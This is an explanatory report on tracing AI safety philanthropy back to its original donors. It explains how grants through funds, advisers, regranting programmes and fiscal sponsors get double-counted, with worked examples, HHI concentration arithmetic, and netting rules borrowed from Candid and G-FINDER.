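# Attributing regranted and pass-through AI safety money to its original donors

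## How AI safety money reaches projects through intermediaries

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, especially systems more capable than today's. Philanthropists pay for much of the work done outside AI companies, and their money often passes through one or two intermediaries before it reaches a project. A fund may collect donations and choose the projects, or a charity may hold the money for a researcher who has no charity of their own. Many funds publish lists of their grants, and so do many of the donors who give to them, so the same dollar can appear in two or three public lists. Adding the lists together gives a total that is too high, while using only one may credit the money to the wrong people.

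### Ten dollars and two lists

Suppose a foundation gives $10 to a fund, and the fund gives the $10 to a researcher. The foundation's published list of grants has one entry, $10 to the fund, and the fund's list has one entry, $10 to the researcher. The two lists add up to $20, although the researcher had only $10 to spend.

The $20 is the gross total, which is the sum of all grants in all funders' lists, including grants from one funder to another. The net total counts each dollar once, at one chosen point in the chain, and here it is $10. Deleting either list gives the net total in this case, but the choice of list determines which funder appears to have paid.

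| Lists kept | Total | Foundation's share | Fund's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $20 | 50% | 50% |
| Foundation's only | $10 | 100% | 0% |
| Fund's only | $10 | 0% | 100% |

Real cases are usually a little worse, because the fund has other donors. Suppose members of the public, who publish nothing, also give the fund $10, and the fund now grants $20 to researchers. The foundation has supplied half. Yet the fund's list gives the right total and no donors at all, while the foundation's list gives one donor and only half the total. Both lists together come to $30, of which the foundation seems to have paid a third. To arrive at one half, one has to match the lists instead of adding them or choosing between them: the fund's list supplies the $20, and the foundation's entry accounts for $10 of what went into the fund. (Even this assumes that the fund has spent everything it received.)

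*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023, updated in January 2025) avoids the double count by leaving out of its chart the grants that Open Philanthropy (a large grantmaker, now Coefficient Giving) made to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The chart already includes the LTFF's own grants. This is the "fund's only" row of the table, and it is a sensible choice for a total, but it makes Open Philanthropy look smaller, and the LTFF larger, than a count by source of money would.

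The definition of the net total includes the words "at one chosen point" because the amount can differ from one point to another. Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several funders split the cost of grants, charges a standard 5% on top of each grant. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, explained in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) that 2% goes to the evaluators who recommend the grant and 3% to the platform. A funder on those terms who wants a project to have $10 pays $10.50. The year can also differ. If the foundation pays the fund in December and the fund pays the researcher in March, the $10 falls in the first year when counted at the donor's end and in the second when counted at the project's end. Either method is fine, but a series that switches methods between the two years will miss the $10 or count it twice.

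### Names for the steps in the chain

An original donor is the person, company, government or endowment whose own money enters the philanthropic chain. An intermediary is any organisation that receives or directs that money on its way to the project. In the example, the foundation is the original donor if the $10 came from an endowment it owns. If a living couple gives the foundation money each year to give away, the couple are the original donors and the foundation is an intermediary, like the fund.

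The definition includes bodies that direct money because some intermediaries mainly advise. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists recommended amounts and notes that some may not become grants if the funder, Jaan Tallinn, finds them too difficult or slow to complete. Tallinn pays for the grants that SFF's recommenders choose, so SFF is an intermediary for this money rather than its donor.

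A regrant is a grant that a grantmaker makes with money it received as a grant or donation. Governments also make regrants. The US National Science Foundation announced an AI safety research programme for 2023 and 2024, and, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, $5 million of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a private funder.

A pooled fund combines money from several donors and decides for itself which grants to make, so no particular grant can be attributed to a particular donor. One pool can also feed another. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the Alignment Project, a British scheme for research on making AI systems do what people intend, has £27 million from a group of partners. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of it. Another partner, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, has several donors of its own, so a list of the scheme's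 partners omits some of the original donors.

A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project that has no charity status of its own. Lightcone Commons does this for individuals whose work qualifies as charitable. A grant list may name the sponsor instead of the project, so a reader may mistake the sponsor for the final recipient. If the sponsor also publishes a list of its own payments, adding the two lists together counts the same money twice.

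A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gives money to the charity, which then legally owns it and makes the grants the donor recommends. Public records usually show the charity and not the donor. Funders on Lightcone Commons may pay from such an account, from a company or from a private bank account. The platform's operators will know who the funders are in each case, but an outsider won't be able to identify a donor from the charity's tax return.

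### Who gives, and who stands in between

A few original donors matter most as of late 2026. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna are the largest, and most of their AI safety money moves through Coefficient Giving. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is the main source of the money that SFF recommends. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt fund Schmidt Sciences, which supports academic research, some of it on AI safety.

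The OpenAI Foundation, a newcomer, is the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI. It counts as an original donor because that stake is its own. The New York Times obtained the foundation's tax filing for 2025, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the figures. The foundation had assets of about $167 billion at the end of the year, nearly all in OpenAI shares or rights to them, and made grants of about $41 million during it. Its giving has since grown. Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026) that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million for a programme on "AI resilience". Only part of that is for AI safety in the usual sense, as the programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba does not give the amount for the fourth area, AI model safety.

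More donors may start giving through intermediaries. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects new AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. Stan did not verify this projection, which covers all philanthropy and is not a forecast for AI safety. If even a small part of the money arrives, much of it will probably come from people with little experience of giving, who have good reason to use a fund or an adviser.

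The intermediaries change faster than the donors do. Coefficient Giving, SFF and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, have been involved for years. But Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, a pooled fund open to the public, as Giving What We Can reported in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Manifund runs a platform for crowdfunding and regrants, and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) and the Tactical Opportunities Fund pool money from several sources. Lightcone Commons opened in July 2026. The LTFF, which had made small grants since 2017, has closed, according to EA Funds, the Centre for Effective Altruism grantmaking programme that housed it. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) introduces a successor with a new team.

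A fund that closes can still pass money to other intermediaries. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the LTFF's managers decided to send part of the remaining balance through Lightcone Commons and give about a quarter to the Transformative AI Fund as a seed grant. A dollar from Moskovitz and Tuna could therefore pass through Coefficient Giving, the LTFF and the Transformative AI Fund before reaching a researcher. If all three publish their grants, that dollar will be listed three times.

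Habryka's tentative list of funders for the first Lightcone Commons round contains most of these complications. Its eight entries total a little over $24 million. Four are named individuals, including Tallinn with $10 million and Moskovitz with about $5 million. Two are anonymous donors, who account for at least $5 million between them. The other two are the LTFF and the ARM Fund, intermediaries that spend what others gave them, at about $2 million each. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* records large past donations to the LTFF from both Open Philanthropy and SFF, so Moskovitz and Tallinn may each be in the list twice, once by name and once inside the LTFF's $2 million. This doesn't make the total wrong, since each dollar is counted once, but the number of donors and the amounts attributed to the largest ones may be wrong.

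### Shares and the concentration index

A donor's share is the amount that the donor supplied, divided by the total from all donors. If donor *i* supplied *x_i* and the total is *X*, the share is *s_i* = *x_i* / *X*, and the shares of all donors add up to 1. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

If three donors give $60, $30 and $10, their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the HHI is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. If all three gave the same amount, the HHI would be 0.33, the lowest value possible with three donors. It is 1 for a single donor and close to 0 for very many small donors. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal donors that would be just as concentrated, which here is 1 / 0.46, or about 2.2.

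Squaring gives the big donors most of the weight, so the $60 donor accounts for 0.36 of the 0.46. If the $10 turns out to have come from ten people who gave $1 each, the HHI falls only to 0.451. If the $60 turns out to have come from two people who gave $30 each, it falls to 0.28. A mistake about who is behind the largest entry in a list therefore affects the HHI much more than a mistake about the small ones.

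The index comes from competition policy, where the shares are those of firms in a market. Official documents usually write the shares as percentages rather than fractions, which multiplies the index by 10,000 (ProMarket, 2024). The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, for an HHI of 2,600, or 0.26 on the scale from 0 to 1. Researchers have applied the index to donors before. *Aid Fragmentation and Proliferation in Pakistan* uses a measure from Knack and Rahman (2004), who studied foreign aid and defined donor fragmentation as one minus the sum of the donors' squared shares.

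In the original $10 example, with one donor and no gifts from the public, the HHI should be 1. Somebody who keeps both lists and treats each funder as a separate donor gets two shares of one half and an HHI of 0.5, even though passing through an intermediary did not make the money any less concentrated.

### Amount, source and concentration

It takes different evidence to determine how much money projects received, whose money it was, and how concentrated the donors are. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

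Adding up the grants made directly to projects, and leaving out grants between funders, gives the total amount without identifying the original donors. Tracing the money to those donors also requires knowing who funded each intermediary and in what shares, which grant lists seldom include. Any error in the donors' shares carries over into the HHI, but an error in the total need not. For example, if the records miss a fifth of every donor's giving, the total is a fifth too low but the HHI is unchanged.

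Money from the two anonymous donors in the Lightcone Commons round counts towards what projects receive, but an outsider cannot tell whose it is. The HHI will be lower if the donors are two people new to the field than if either of them already gives through another entry on the list.

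## Telling the kinds of intermediary apart

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, runs on a $36 million grant. Coefficient Giving picked Redwood for the grant, and Stan names Coefficient as the funder, as most people in the field would. But Coefficient mostly recommends grants for other people to pay for, so naming it doesn't establish whose money this was, though it was very likely Moskovitz and Tuna's. Tracing the money from the named funder to the original donors takes a different step for an adviser than for a pooled fund or a fiscal sponsor, so it is best to start by identifying what kind of body each intermediary is.

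### Four questions

For each body between the donor and the project, one should ask who owned the money before that body handled it, who chose the project, whose name appears in the public record, and whether the body also publishes its own grant list.

Asking who owned the money before the intermediary received it leads back to the original donor. If that owner also received the money as a gift, the same question applies to them, and so on until the search reaches someone who gave their own money. Asking who owned the money on the day of the grant would end the search at the fund, because a donor who pays into a fund gives up legal ownership.

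The types of intermediary differ in who chooses the projects, so this deserves its own column in any dataset. Who chose a project doesn't affect whose money it was. SFF's 2025 round had twelve recommenders but one funder, Tallinn, so the HHI for that round's money is 1, however much the recommenders disagreed.

The name in the record shows what needs correcting. If the intermediary has its own grant list, that list shows where the same money may appear again.

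| Type | Who owned the money before | Who chooses the project | Name the record usually shows | Own grant list? | Attribution rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A client | The client, on the adviser's recommendation | Often the adviser | Often, but incomplete | Credit the client with the whole grant |
| Pooled fund | Several donors | The fund's managers | The fund | Usually | Divide each grant among the donors in proportion to what they supplied |
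| Regranting programme | The programme's donors | One regrantor with a set budget | The regrantor or the programme | Usually | Credit whoever filled that regrantor's budget |
| Fiscal sponsor | The donor backing the project | That donor | The sponsor, as recipient | Sometimes | Credit the donor and enter the project as recipient |
| Donor-advised fund | The account holder | The account holder | The charity that runs the account | Usually only a tax return | Credit the account holder if known; otherwise enter "undisclosed" |

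The types describe what an organisation does with a particular grant, so several of the organisations below belong in two or three rows.

### Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures

Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and Coefficient Giving advises it. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a philanthropy centre at Stanford University, Tuna said the couple chose not to hire their own foundation staff. Instead, they worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to create a separate project whose research other donors could also use. That project became Open Philanthropy, then Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

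It is now less safe to read "Open Philanthropy" as "Good Ventures", or "Good Ventures" as "Moskovitz and Tuna". Both readings did little harm in the years when there were few other donors.

Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reported over $200 million from such donors in 2025, out of a total of more than $1 billion. The letter also reported that total giving grew by more than 50%, so the 2024 total was probably around $650 million. Other donors therefore supplied about 15% of the total in 2024 and 20% in 2025, though these shares are approximate because the reported figures are rounded minimums.

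The outside share is probably lower in AI safety. When the organisation changed its name, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million on its recommendations, mostly to global health. Coefficient's giving for technical AI safety research was $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. A fifth of that would be about $31 million from outside donors, which looks too high. Crediting Moskovitz and Tuna with all $157 million is a fair approximation for 2025, as long as the dataset labels it as one.

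Crediting Coefficient's grants to a single client may not stay fair for long. Since Coefficient changed its name, its programme areas have been funds that other donors can join, and each fund aims to pool money from several donors. In the table's terms, Coefficient is turning from an adviser into a set of pooled funds, so attributing its AI grants requires finding out what each donor put into the AI fund.

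One also can't infer the outside share of Coefficient's AI fund from the outside share of its total funding. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient and Good Ventures had raised their commitments to GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion over three years. If most of that money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the outside share of Coefficient's total could fall even while outside money in the AI fund grows.

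Treating Good Ventures as the only source of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving is the opposite error, because it leaves out money that is theirs. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports about $10 billion in the foundation, $11 billion in Moskovitz's personal fortune and further money in donor-advised funds. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists several bodies that award the grants its staff recommend, including Good Ventures, donor-advised funds, a public charity called Coefficient Giving Advisors and a social welfare organisation called the Coefficient Giving Action Fund. A tally of Good Ventures' own grants would therefore probably miss part of what the couple gave.

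This also makes "non-Good Ventures" an awkward category, since it would include a gift from the couple's own donor-advised fund. For 2025, though, Tuna described the $200 million as coming from donors beyond her and her husband, so it excludes such gifts.

Donors who take a tailored list of grants from Coefficient Giving can pay the grantees themselves or leave the contracts and payments to Coefficient, according to its *Custom grant portfolios*. Public records may name only whichever of the two paid the grant. Coefficient's databases are also incomplete, because it publishes many of its grants but makes exceptions where publication could create safety risks, for example for people working in sensitive political settings.

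According to *Partner With Us*, Coefficient Giving advises outside donors free of charge, so the full amount they give on its recommendation should reach the grantee.

Tuna chairs the boards of the two entities that employ most of Coefficient's staff, and Moskovitz sits on both, so the couple have some influence over grants that other people pay for. A study of power over the field might count that influence, but it doesn't make them the donors of those grants.

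### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's records

SFF is also an adviser, but its records are much easier to use. The first column of its table for the 2025 round, "Source", lists Jaan Tallinn in every row. The next columns give the organisation, the amounts the recommenders favoured, the total, the charity that receives the money and its purpose. Anyone copying the table only has to take the donor from the "Source" column, not from the top of the web page.

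It is tempting to skip that column and treat SFF as another name for Tallinn. This gives the wrong answer for the second half of 2023, when the round had two funders. The table that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published has one column for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, and three for Tallinn's money. FLI's column has four grants, which add up to $1,548,000:

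| Recipient | FLI |
|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $769,000 |
| The Future Society | $365,000 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $252,000 |
| AI Impacts | $162,000 |

This is about 7% of the $21.29 million that SFF expected the funders to distribute, so the total for Tallinn would be only a little too high. The error can be much larger for a single recipient. For example, $365,000 of The Future Society's $376,000 came from FLI and $11,000 came from Tallinn.

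The column still may not show the original donor. FLI takes donations, including $1 million from Moskovitz and Tuna about a decade ago, according to Forbes India. It seems unlikely that any of that was left by 2023, but this is not known. FLI is still an intermediary for whatever part of its $1.5 million came from other people's gifts, so the question about ownership applies to FLI too.

The three columns in Tallinn's table are for SFF, a related company (Survival and Flourishing Corp) and Lightspeed Grants, a separate process with its own recommenders. Lightspeed accounted for $9.62 million of the $21.29 million. A dataset that combined this table with a list of Lightspeed's grants would count those grants twice. Tallinn also gave $1 million on his own initiative to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for which the recommenders had arrived at $223,000. The funder can overrule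 SFF, which is one more reason to call SFF an adviser.

### Pooled funds and Longview's three kinds of money

Longview Philanthropy handles money in three ways, only one of which is easy to trace from outside. One is to draw up giving strategies for wealthy clients, who then pay for the grants themselves, so Longview is the adviser and the client is the donor. If the client's name isn't public, the right entry is "undisclosed client of Longview", because "Longview" alone could combine several donors into one.

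Longview also runs private pooled funds, including the Frontier AI Fund, for people who give more than $100,000. It sends reports on these funds only to the donors, which lets it support confidential projects. An outsider who knows neither the grants nor the donors can't work out which donors funded which grants.

The Emerging Challenges Fund, which is now closing, was the public one. In 2025 it received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors and made six grants. The average gift was about $690, and nobody can say that a particular donor paid for a particular grant. For most purposes a single line reading "small donors" will do, provided that the HHI does not treat the line as one person. (If two or three people gave most of the money, they should have lines of their own.)

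The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, founded in 2023, pools larger gifts to fill urgent gaps and has raised about $30 million in three years. Identifying its donors matters much more at that scale, because any of them may also appear elsewhere in the data under their own names.

Coefficient gave Longview general operating support in Longview's early years. That money paid for Longview's own operations, so it doesn't make Coefficient's donors a source of the grants that Longview's clients make.

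### Regranting programmes with delegated budgets

In a regranting programme, donors supply the money and the programme divides it among individuals, called regrantors, who each decide alone what to support. Manifund has run one for AI safety every year since 2023. When it announced the 2025 programme, Manifund had raised $2.25 million and named its first ten regrantors, most of them working at AI safety organisations or AI companies. Each had a budget of at least $100,000, usually for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Thirteen regrantors eventually gave away $2 million, and the total since 2023 has reached $5.2 million.

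Manifund is seeking between $2 million and $5 million for 2026. The larger programme would initially give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each, a total of $4 million before any top-ups. Manifund asks donors to add 5% for its own costs.

Manifund publishes more about its grants than most funders do, but the most prominent names are those of the people who chose the grants. For example, it describes an August 2023 grant of $143,000 to Timaeus, an AI safety research group, as coming "from" Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch, who were the regrantors. A dataset that recorded them as the donors would credit four people who may not have contributed any of the money and omit whoever did.

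A regrantor's grants should be credited to the donors who funded that regrantor's budget. Manifund lets donors support the programme as a whole, add to the budget of a regrantor they trust, or nominate a regrantor. Suppose donor X gives $200,000 to the programme, which splits it equally between regrantors A and B, and donor Y gives $100,000 for B alone. A's grants are all X's money, and B's are half X's and half Y's. Treating the programme as one pool would assign a third of every grant to Y, including A's grants, to which Y contributed nothing. When the regrantors' budgets are not public, treating the programme as one pool is the best available method.

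Aidan O'Gara, one of Manifund's 2025 regrantors, was also a grantmaker at Longview. Manifund said a Manifund budget would let him make small, quick grants and some that Longview might not want to endorse publicly. So a search for O'Gara's grants turns up grants funded by two sets of donors, and knowing his employer doesn't help tell them apart.

Speculation Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) work in a similar way, with a single donor. People called Speculators, chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, approve quick grants before the main round has finished. SFF's rules allow them to remain anonymous, but this doesn't affect attribution because Tallinn funds their budgets in these rounds. Speculation Grants came to about $7.7 million in the 2025 round.

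Speculation Grants make SFF's totals easy to misread. SFF's table lists the Speculation Grant in brackets beside the total recommendation, but the earlier grant counts towards the recommendation, so an organisation should receive the larger of the two amounts, not the sum. The Secure AI Project has a recommendation of $383,000 and a Speculation Grant of $520,000, so it gets $520,000, not $903,000. In the 2025 table, seven recipients had a Speculation Grant larger than their recommendation. The differences add up to $0.59 million, which matches the excess that SFF reports for the round.

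### Fiscal sponsors and the "Receiving Charity" column

SFF cannot recommend money to an individual researcher who has no fiscal sponsor, and a nonprofit project without charity status needs a host. Many rows in SFF's tables therefore list both an organisation, which the donor is backing, and a separate receiving charity, which holds the money for it.

Somebody who adds up the 2025 table by receiving charity gets a different list of grantees from somebody who adds it up by organisation. These are the amounts recommended under the names of four charities:

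| Receiving charity | Total in its name | For its own work | For other projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $2,508,000 | $1,311,000 | $1,197,000 |
| The Hack Foundation | $1,784,000 | $0 | $1,784,000 |
| Ashgro | $1,609,500 | $0 | $1,609,500 |
| Rethink Priorities | $1,091,000 | $194,000 | $897,000 |

Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind Lightcone Commons, is the largest recipient in the round when grants are grouped by receiving charity. When they are grouped by organisation, it is fifth and the AI Futures Project is first, with $2,035,000. Almost half the money in Lightcone's name was for AI Lab Watch, Missing Measures and two independent researchers, John Wentworth and David Lorell. Grouping by receiving charity also makes Ashgro and the Hack Foundation look like major grantees, although the round contains no grants for their own work. Ashgro's total includes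 half of a $593,000 recommendation for the Eisenstat Research Program, which had two receiving charities.

People tend to mistake a sponsor for a funder when they work from the recipient's records. A project's bank statement will show a payment from its sponsor, and a project that lists its supporters may include the sponsor. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received its SFF recommendations in 2023 and 2025 through Founders Pledge. Founders Pledge also advises entrepreneurs on their giving and makes grants, so its name would look natural in a list of the Centre's donors. The donors of this money were Tallinn and, in 2023, FLI.

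The recipient named in a grant record can differ from the programme the grant funds. The training programme now called ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) began as a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), hence its earlier name, SERI MATS. In 2023 Open Philanthropy made a grant to Conjecture, a London AI company, for SERI MATS. Somebody who sorts Open Philanthropy's grants by recipient will see a grant to an AI company, and somebody looking for MATS among the recipients may conclude that there was no grant.

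SFF's 2023 table lists MATS twice, with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative as the receiving charity each time. The main programme was due $885,000 from a Speculation Grant, and MATS London has a separate row for $282,300. By 2025 the programme had its own charity, MATS Research, Inc., which is listed as both the recipient and the receiving charity. Matching on recipients' names alone would produce three organisations. Conjecture is a company, so it doesn't meet the definition of a fiscal sponsor, but it held the same place in the chain and the same rule applies. The donor is whoever supplied Open Philanthropy's money, and the project is MATS.

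### Bodies of two types, and grantees that make grants

In 2023, the Center for Applied Rationality received Lightcone Infrastructure's SFF money as its sponsor. In 2025, Lightcone was itself receiving money for four other projects. A dataset that gives each organisation one fixed type would misclassify Lightcone in one of those years, so the type has to be recorded for each grant.

Even the largest foundations can be original donors for some grants and intermediaries for others. In 2022 Open Philanthropy ran a $150 million Regranting Challenge, which gave money to other grantmakers, including the Gates Foundation, to make grants in areas they knew better. The Gates Foundation is normally an original donor in this report's sense because it spends its own endowment, but it was an intermediary for the grants it made with this money.

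A single grant can be of two types. In 2026 Manifund wants regrantors who work at AI companies to fund part of their own budgets, with Manifund as fiscal sponsor for that money. If a regrantor puts in $50,000 and Manifund's donors put in another $50,000, the regrantor is the original donor of half the budget and only the decision-maker for the other half. Unless the regrantor earmarks the two halves, it makes sense to split each grant equally between the regrantor and Manifund's donors. Outsiders can do this only if the record states the regrantor's own contribution.

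A harder case is a grantee that starts to make grants. BlueDot Impact has run AI safety courses since 2022 and began giving small grants to people and projects in 2026. It has estimated its grants at about $400,000 and plans to increase them tenfold. Coefficient Giving is one of its funders. If a donor gives BlueDot money specifically for regranting, BlueDot is an ordinary intermediary for that money. If the donor gives general support, which BlueDot can spend on anything, no specific part of the gift can be attributed to its grants rather than to other spending such as salaries.

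There are two reasonable ways to treat general support to BlueDot. One is to regard BlueDot as the final recipient and its grants as running costs, like rent. The other is to treat BlueDot as a small pooled fund for the grants, credit them to its donors in proportion to what each gave, and subtract them from what BlueDot received for its own work. Each donor's total is the same either way, but the second treatment adds the people BlueDot supported to the list of recipients. Adding BlueDot's grant list to its donors' lists would count the $400,000 twice.

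For sums this small, the first treatment is less work and loses little. But if BlueDot gave away $4 million a year, that would be nearly as much as Manifund hopes to give in 2026, and it would be odd to treat Manifund as a funder and BlueDot as a school. Any cut-off is arbitrary, but a rule such as looking through a grantee once its own grants exceed a tenth of its spending is easy to apply, as long as it covers every grantee and not only those that announce their grants.

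## Reaching a total that counts each dollar once

With a type assigned to every intermediary, the grant lists can go into one spreadsheet. Its sum will still be the gross total. Netting means finding the entries that repeat money and taking them out. It has four steps:

1. List every grant with its funder, recipient, amount, date and purpose, and note whether the funder has paid the money or only promised it. Where a fiscal sponsor holds the money, enter the project as the recipient.
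2. Flag each grant whose recipient is also a funder on the list.
3. For each flagged grant, look for the outgoing grants that it helped to pay for.
4. Where those grants are on the list, remove one side.

People tend to skip the third step, but a flagged entry is only a possible duplicate. Longview doesn't publish a list of grants from its private funds, so a foundation's gift to one of them appears once and should stay in the total. Coefficient Giving's early support for Longview's own operations should stay too.

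The procedure works for chains of any length. For example, a dollar that passes through Coefficient Giving, the LTFF and the Transformative AI Fund before reaching a researcher appears on three lists. Deleting the two entries whose recipient is another funder leaves only the grant to the researcher.

Names cause many of the counting errors. Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving are the same funder, and US foundations' tax returns usually give a recipient's name and address but no identifying number. OpenGrants' *What has this foundation actually funded?*, a guide to a dataset built from those returns, grades each match from A, where the return includes the recipient's tax number, to D, a probable match on the name. Anything below B is only a lead. The total will be too high if a missed match leaves the same money in twice, and too low if a false match removes money that was counted only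 once.

### Two ways to remove the duplicate

In the earlier example, a foundation gives a fund $10 and members of the public together give it another $10. If the foundation also gives $80 directly to projects, projects receive $100, but the two published lists add up to $110.

One can delete the foundation's $10 grant to the fund, or keep it and reduce the fund's grants by $10.

| | Foundation | Fund | Total |
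|---|---|---|---|
| Lists as published | $90 | $20 | $110 |
| Delete the foundation's grant to the fund | $80 | $20 | $100 |
| Reduce the fund's grants by $10 | $90 | $10 | $100 |

The total is the same because both methods subtract the same $10. In general:

Net total = gross total − grants from one listed funder to another

The two methods give the foundation and the fund different shares. Deleting the foundation's grant credits the $10 to the fund, which is useful for showing who chose the projects. Subtracting the $10 from the fund's grants credits it to the foundation, which is useful for showing whose money it was. In that case, the $10 left in the fund's row came from the public, so the row should be labeled "fund's other donors".

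Subtracting the foundation's gift from the fund's grants can produce a negative number. If the foundation gives the fund $30 to last three years and the fund grants $20 in the first year, the fund's row comes to −$10. The negative number means that the fund hasn't spent the whole gift yet, and the total is still right. Replacing the −$10 with zero would make the total $10 too high.

### McAleese's treatment of the Long-Term Future Fund

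Stephen McAleese used the first method, which keeps the LTFF's own grants, for the chart in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Deleting the LTFF's list instead would have removed many of the smallest projects from his data, because the LTFF's median AI safety grant was $25,000, compared with $257,000 for Open Philanthropy.

His figures for 2023 show how the choice affects the shares. He put AI safety spending at about $46 million for Open Philanthropy, $30 million for SFF and $4.3 million for the LTFF. He estimated the LTFF figure by assuming that about two thirds of the fund's $6.67 million in grants went to AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF $3.1 million that year. If the LTFF spent that gift in the same proportions as the rest of its money, about $2.1 million of it went to AI safety.

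| 2023, AI safety only | LTFF credited | Open Philanthropy credited |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46.0 million (57%) | $48.1 million (60%) |
| SFF | $30.0 million (37%) | $30.0 million (37%) |
| LTFF, or its other donors | $4.3 million (5%) | $2.2 million (3%) |
| Total | $80.3 million | $80.3 million |

This assumes that the $46 million, like his chart, leaves out the gift to the LTFF. The total is still correct because the LTFF's own list already contains whatever part of the gift reached AI safety projects. Open Philanthropy's share comes out two to three percentage points too low, a small error because the LTFF was small. Correcting it changes the LTFF's row much more, removing nearly half its money. The same method would give a more misleading picture of the donors behind grants to independent researchers, where the LTFF mattered most.

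McAleese's total may still count some SFF money twice. He notes that SFF also made significant donations to the LTFF, but the only deduction he describes is for Open Philanthropy. If SFF's figures include those donations, his total is too high by that amount. He counted Lightspeed Grants, which shares its main funder with SFF, as part of SFF's total.

### The National Science Foundation's programme

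Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a National Science Foundation (NSF) programme that Open Philanthropy helped fund, raises the same problem. Open Philanthropy placed its $5 million grant in its focus area for risks from advanced AI, so anyone who adds up the grants in that area will probably include it.

McAleese put the whole NSF programme, including Open Philanthropy's $5 million, at $10 million in each of 2023 and 2024. Adding Open Philanthropy's $5 million to that $20 million gives $25 million for research that received $20 million. His main chart avoids this double counting because it leaves out academic grants. But his January 2025 table for 2024 lists the full $10 million from NSF beside $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy. That table repeats money only if Open Philanthropy's database dates its grant to 2024. If the date is 2023, the duplicate is in the 2023 figures. Over the two years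 together, the duplicate is $5 million, or about 4% of the $130 million he gives for the two funders.

The effect is larger when comparing governments with philanthropists. NSF's own contribution was $15 million, so crediting the agency with $20 million overstates the government's contribution by a third. This is an easy mistake to make from the agency's announcements, which described a first set of awards as a $10.9 million investment in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The partners' part of that would be about $2.7 million if they funded a quarter of every award, and could be as much as $5 million if NSF spent their gift first.

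NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), also names both Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners. Good Ventures is the foundation that Open Philanthropy advised, so the two names cover the same $5 million. The call had two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, so one entry in Open Philanthropy's database corresponds to awards from two rounds.

### Rules from philanthropy and global health

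Researchers who track other kinds of giving have long faced this problem. Candid, a US nonprofit, processes about three million grants a year, worth more than $180 billion. According to its *Grants data fact sheet*, Candid excludes from its overall totals every grant to an organisation that is also a grantmaker in the dataset. Clerkin (2025), in *3 pitfalls to avoid when analyzing the dollars going to your cause*, calls this flagging and filtering. Candid includes these grants when it reports by funder, so its figures for individual funders can add up to more than its overall total.

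Candid's rule is quick because it leaves out the matching step, but Candid acknowledges that it also removes grants that supported an organisation's own work. In AI safety, BlueDot's $400,000 in grants would make it a grantmaker, so the rule would remove everything Coefficient Giving gave for BlueDot's courses. Lightcone Infrastructure became a grantmaker in 2026 by opening Lightcone Commons, so in a dataset covering 2025 and 2026, the rule would remove everything SFF recommended in Lightcone's name in 2025, even money that Lightcone was only holding for other projects. Candid's rule suits a dataset of millions of grants, where nobody can check each one, but AI safety has few enough funders that one person can do the checking.

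G-FINDER, an annual survey of spending on global health research, uses a different method. Policy Cures Research, an Australian think tank, sends the survey to more than 900 organisations. The think tank's *Funding flows* distinguishes "inward" funding, which goes to an intermediary, from "onward" funding, which the intermediary passes to developers of drugs, vaccines and other products. The default view, called direct funding, counts inward funding but not onward funding. The indirect view, added in 2022, counts onward funding instead. Both views include money that goes straight to developers.

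The two views give substantially different totals, partly because some intermediaries report little or none of their onward funding, which makes the indirect figure too low. Deleting all of an intermediary's grants, rather than reducing them by the amount of a known gift, also removes money given by donors who aren't on the list. G-FINDER can delete them because it asks intermediaries to report what they received, and Policy Cures Research asks them for an identifier that links the money received to the money passed on.

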